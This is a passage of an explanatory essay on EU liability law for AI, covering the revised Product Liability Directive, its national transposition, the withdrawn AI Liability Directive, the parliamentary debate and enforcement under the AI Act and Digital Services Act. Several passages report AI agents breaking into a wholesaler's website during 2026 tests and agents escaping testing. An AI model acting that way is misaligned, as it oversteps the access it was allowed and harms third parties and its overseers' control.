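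An app that predates the new law can come under it if the company substantially modifies the app. Under recital 40, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, and the modified product then counts as reaching the market on the day of the change. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) slightly overstates this by suggesting that any update may qualify. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, Article 4 requires a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, alter the existing one or increase the risk.

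Suppose the imaginary app launched in 2022 with the lower weights, which put the diet video second. In January 2027 the company raises the weights on comments and minutes, and the video moves to first place. The girl's lawyer would call this a substantial modification because it changes what the feed does and makes it more dangerous. The company would look for a line in its 2022 risk assessment that covered such changes. Nightly retraining is harder to classify because each night's change may be small, even if the feed is far more dangerous after a year.

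Chatbots will probably come under the new law sooner than feeds, because chatbot makers often release new models under new names, and a claimant can plausibly argue that each one is a new product.

### Which countries are ready?

All 27 member states must have their national laws in place by 9 December, but many will miss the deadline. When Reed Smith surveyed them in about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany has finished since then. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the law was published on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

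| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted by early December | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared by August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps but no published draft in August | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

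Some countries in the lower rows may have made progress during the autumn. The Netherlands was still at the committee stage in September, when its government answered members' questions in the *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation closed on 12 November. But on 4 December, Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website. The draft is meant to take effect on 9 December, which now looks very unlikely.

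The European Commission can take countries that miss a directive's deadline to court, but the process is slow. It starts with a letter of formal notice, and governments then have two months to respond. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported this two-month limit when nearly all member states had missed deadlines for other directives.

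An injured person in a country that is late in adopting the Directive cannot rely on it directly. The Court of Justice has held since 1986 that a directive does not by itself give people rights against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. If the girl lived in Vienna, her lawyer would have to argue that Austria's product liability act of 1988 covers a new feed. If that failed, she might have a claim against Austria, because the Court ruled in *Francovich* (1991) that a state can owe compensation to people harmed by its failure to adopt a directive. Austrian taxpayers would then pay for an injury that the company was meant to pay for under the Directive.

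## What became of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive?

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have given people suing over AI systems under national fault law easier access to evidence and some help proving causation, but they would still have had to prove fault. National fault law still governs many losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Some members of the European Parliament now want a new liability law. Others think the AI Act is enough, although its fines do not compensate the people harmed.

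### Parliament asks for strict liability

The European Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is such a request, with a full draft law attached. Parliament adopted the request by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft concerned operators, the people or businesses that control the risk of running an AI system. The operator of a high-risk system would have been strictly liable for injuries and property damage, except those caused by force majeure, such as an earthquake. It could not have avoided liability by arguing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. It would also have needed insurance.

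In return, the draft capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million for each operation of a system. If one malfunction injured 50 hospital patients, they would have shared the €2 million, an average of €40,000 each. Like the American cap on nuclear liability, the cap would have left victims or taxpayers with most of the cost of a large disaster.

The girl's video app would probably not have counted as high-risk, because the draft mainly addressed systems that endanger people at random, for instance in a public square. For systems that were not high-risk, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise. The video company would have had to show, among other things, that it had chosen a suitable system and monitored what it did, which would have been difficult if it monitored only watching time. The Commission did not adopt this rule, which would have been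 the best one on fault for the girl.

### Court orders for evidence

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) postponed the question of strict liability to a review five years after the new rules were due to take effect. Most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, and the Commission feared that making defendants disprove fault would hamper innovation. Until the review, each country would keep its own definitions of fault and damage, and the directive would add two measures to help claimants prove their cases.

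Article 3 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, on much the same conditions as under the Product Liability Directive. Suppose that software for sorting job applications rejects a woman, and she suspects discrimination. She would first ask the employer or the software's provider for the relevant records. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone. If she had already sued and the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the records were meant to prove, unless the defendant could show otherwise.

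This would have improved her position. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may hold the employer's silence against it.

Article 3 would not have helped the girl, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary of the EU's main AI law, lists hiring, exam scoring, credit decisions and safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, but not video feeds. The disclosure rule in the Product Liability Directive is not limited to high-risk systems, so it is more useful to her than the one the Commission withdrew.

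### From fault to output to injury

Article 4 divided causation into two links. The defendant's fault had to lead to the AI system's output, and the output had to lead to the damage. A court would presume the first link if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved fault, or the court had presumed it after a refusal to disclose evidence. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly meant to prevent the damage that occurred.
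- The fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court also found the first link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption in every case.

The earlier figures for the imaginary app illustrate how much this might have helped. Suppose the girl has proved that the company was careless to release its formula without testing it on minors. Normally she must also show that a careful formula would have prevented her illness, but the choice of formula accounts for only 40% of serious injuries among young users. Under Article 4, the court would presume that the company's carelessness had put dangerous videos at the top of her feed, and she would have to show only that those videos made her ill. Without dangerous videos,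 injuries would fall from 1,000 a year to 450, so the videos account for 55% of them.

That would be just enough where a claimant needs a probability above 50%, but not where courts demand near-certainty, because the proposal left the standard of proof to national law. The company could also rebut the presumption by showing that a carefully chosen formula, such as the one with lower weights, would have shown her the same videos.

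According to recital 15, the directive did not need to cover damage from a person's own decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The drafters reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. If a girl had been harmed by following a chatbot's plan for living on 500 calories a day, its developer would have cited that recital. The Commission published the proposal two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reasoning looks weak now, because even a claimant who can read the advice cannot see whether careless training led the model to give it.

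### Fault when nobody chose the behaviour

The proposal described fault as a human act or omission, so a claimant would have had to identify someone's carelessness behind the system's behavior, such as a poorly chosen objective, a missing test or a failure to read complaints.

The duty most likely to help the girl appears in recital 24, which suggests that national law might require a business to keep certain groups away from a particular AI system. She could argue that the company was at fault for using an engagement formula on fifteen-year-olds at all, whichever videos it selected. The viewers whose migraines came from an unknown mechanism would still have had no claim, because nobody was at fault.

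The AI agent that broke into a wholesaler's website to find a price fits the proposal better. One of the Commission's examples of a likely causal link was a failure to limit where a system operates, followed by damage outside those limits. If the wholesaler could prove that the developer had carelessly left the agent's tools unrestricted, a court might well have presumed that this led to the break-in. But the wholesaler would have had to prove the carelessness without the developer's records, because a general shop assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The proposal therefore offered the least help with proving fault in some of the cases where outsiders find that hardest.

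### Criticism from two directions

Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned two studies, and both authors wanted a different law. The German law professor Philipp Hacker thought the proposal covered too little. His study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), criticized the Commission for an abridged analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. He recommended a directly applicable regulation on liability for all software, combining fault-based and strict liability.

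Hacker also wanted to cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whereas Hacker (2022) had argued for applying high-risk liability to such models only in specific high-risk uses. According to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, the 2024 study also proposed letting claimants who were not competitors obtain evidence by showing only that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. That would have solved much of the wholesaler's problem. MediaLaws objects that a claimant might later become a competitor and misuse the information, but a court could reduce that risk by restricting who sees it.

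Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, thought adopting the Commission's text unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. Claimants would have to prove so much before the presumption applied that judges would go back to familiar national rules. Rules would then still differ between countries, and having a directive in place would make a better law harder to pass. Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk systems, under which victims could always sue a single operator, and that operator could recover its costs from other companies in the supply chain.

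The prediction about judges is plausible, since lawyers seldom use a complicated rule that gains them little. A single defendant would also spare victims from having to find out who made the mistake. But a small operator may be unable to pay, and the developer's standard terms may prevent it from recovering the money. Bertolini would also limit the rule to high-risk systems, so it would not help the girl.

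### The withdrawal

Government opposition to the directive was growing before the Commission abandoned it. MediaLaws, citing the news service MLex, reports that France, Italy and Denmark repeated their objections at a meeting in November 2024. Governments' concerns included how complex the text would be for victims, and some called for its withdrawal.

The Commission announced the planned withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's reason, "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider another proposal or a different approach. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, which led to speculation about American pressure. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says such pressure may have contributed but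 that the proposal's prospects were already poor, a view that the governments' earlier objections support.

Parliament was divided too. In May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal. The legal affairs committee had planned to vote in January 2026, but the proposal was formally withdrawn on 6 October 2025.

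### The claims left to national law

Most of the claims that the Product Liability Directive excludes now fall under national fault law, without any AI-specific help from the EU. These include claims by businesses, claims for purely financial losses, and claims for damage to property that people use only for work. They also include claims against someone who uses an AI system carelessly but did not make or supply it, such as a hospital that ignores a warning about its diagnostic software. Victims of discrimination and privacy violations have some help from other EU laws, but not the right to evidence in Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive.

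Countries will differ on whether victims can recover purely financial losses. German fault law protects health and property, but it generally covers purely financial loss only if the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim or caused the loss deliberately and immorally. French law has no such general exclusion. A wholesaler that spends €20,000 investigating an AI agent's break-in might therefore recover the money in France but not in Germany. The withdrawn directive would not have removed this difference, because it left each country to decide which losses count.

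There is another gap for experimental models, as there is in American product law. Anyone in Europe harmed by an escaped test agent would have to rely on national fault law.

### The debate after the agent incidents

The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 revived the argument. When Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," and wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

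The comparison misses the gap in the law, because the Product Liability Directive already covers both chargers and software. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, since experimental models fall outside that directive. Agius Saliba's request would achieve less. The presumption in Article 4 would add little, because the victim of an escaped test agent usually knows who trained it and who ran it. The victim would need the test records, which Article 3 would provide only if the agent counted as high-risk.

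Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Her point about timing is reasonable, because parts of the AI Act are not yet in force and the Product Liability Directive has no track record with AI. Her argument about competitiveness is less convincing. The Commission had proposed the directive partly to spare companies from dealing with 27 sets of national rules, and estimated that it would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. That gain is small, but it hardly suggests that harmonized liability rules would badly damage the industry.

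The division does not follow party lines exactly. In the same debate, Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the directive, called for an international inspection regime with liability requirements. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had told an interviewer that the act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, defended the withdrawal. Soares reports him saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Those governments would also have to approve any new proposal. The agent incidents may have changed some minds, but if they haven't, a law that goes further than the 2022 text would be harder to pass.

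### What regulators can do instead

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others. One of its nine bans covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. The ban applies to systems that distort someone's behaviour in a seriously harmful way, even if that was not their objective, so a regulator would not have to prove that anyone meant to hurt the girl. A company can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice and up to 3% for most other violations.

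Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Jahangir writes that it soon sent questions about safety practices to several companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' break-ins. Unlike a private claimant, a regulator can demand records before anyone has a plausible claim for damages.

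The Digital Services Act is more relevant to feeds. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their recommender systems create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. If a platform's current recommendation formula causes 400 extra injuries among 10 million young users, the Commission can demand a safer one without identifying the 400 people, whereas in court each of them would have to prove their own case.

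The Commission has used these powers against addictive design. In 2024 it opened investigations into TikTok and Meta over features that might encourage compulsive use by minors. That year TikTok also agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke the Digital Services Act. TikTok rejected this finding. A company can respond to a preliminary finding or offer changes before the final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

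Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation, under EU and national law, for losses caused by a platform's violation of its duties (Article 54). National courts may not contradict a final Commission finding against a platform, so a user could rely on that finding instead of proving the violation herself, but she would still have to prove that the violation made her ill.
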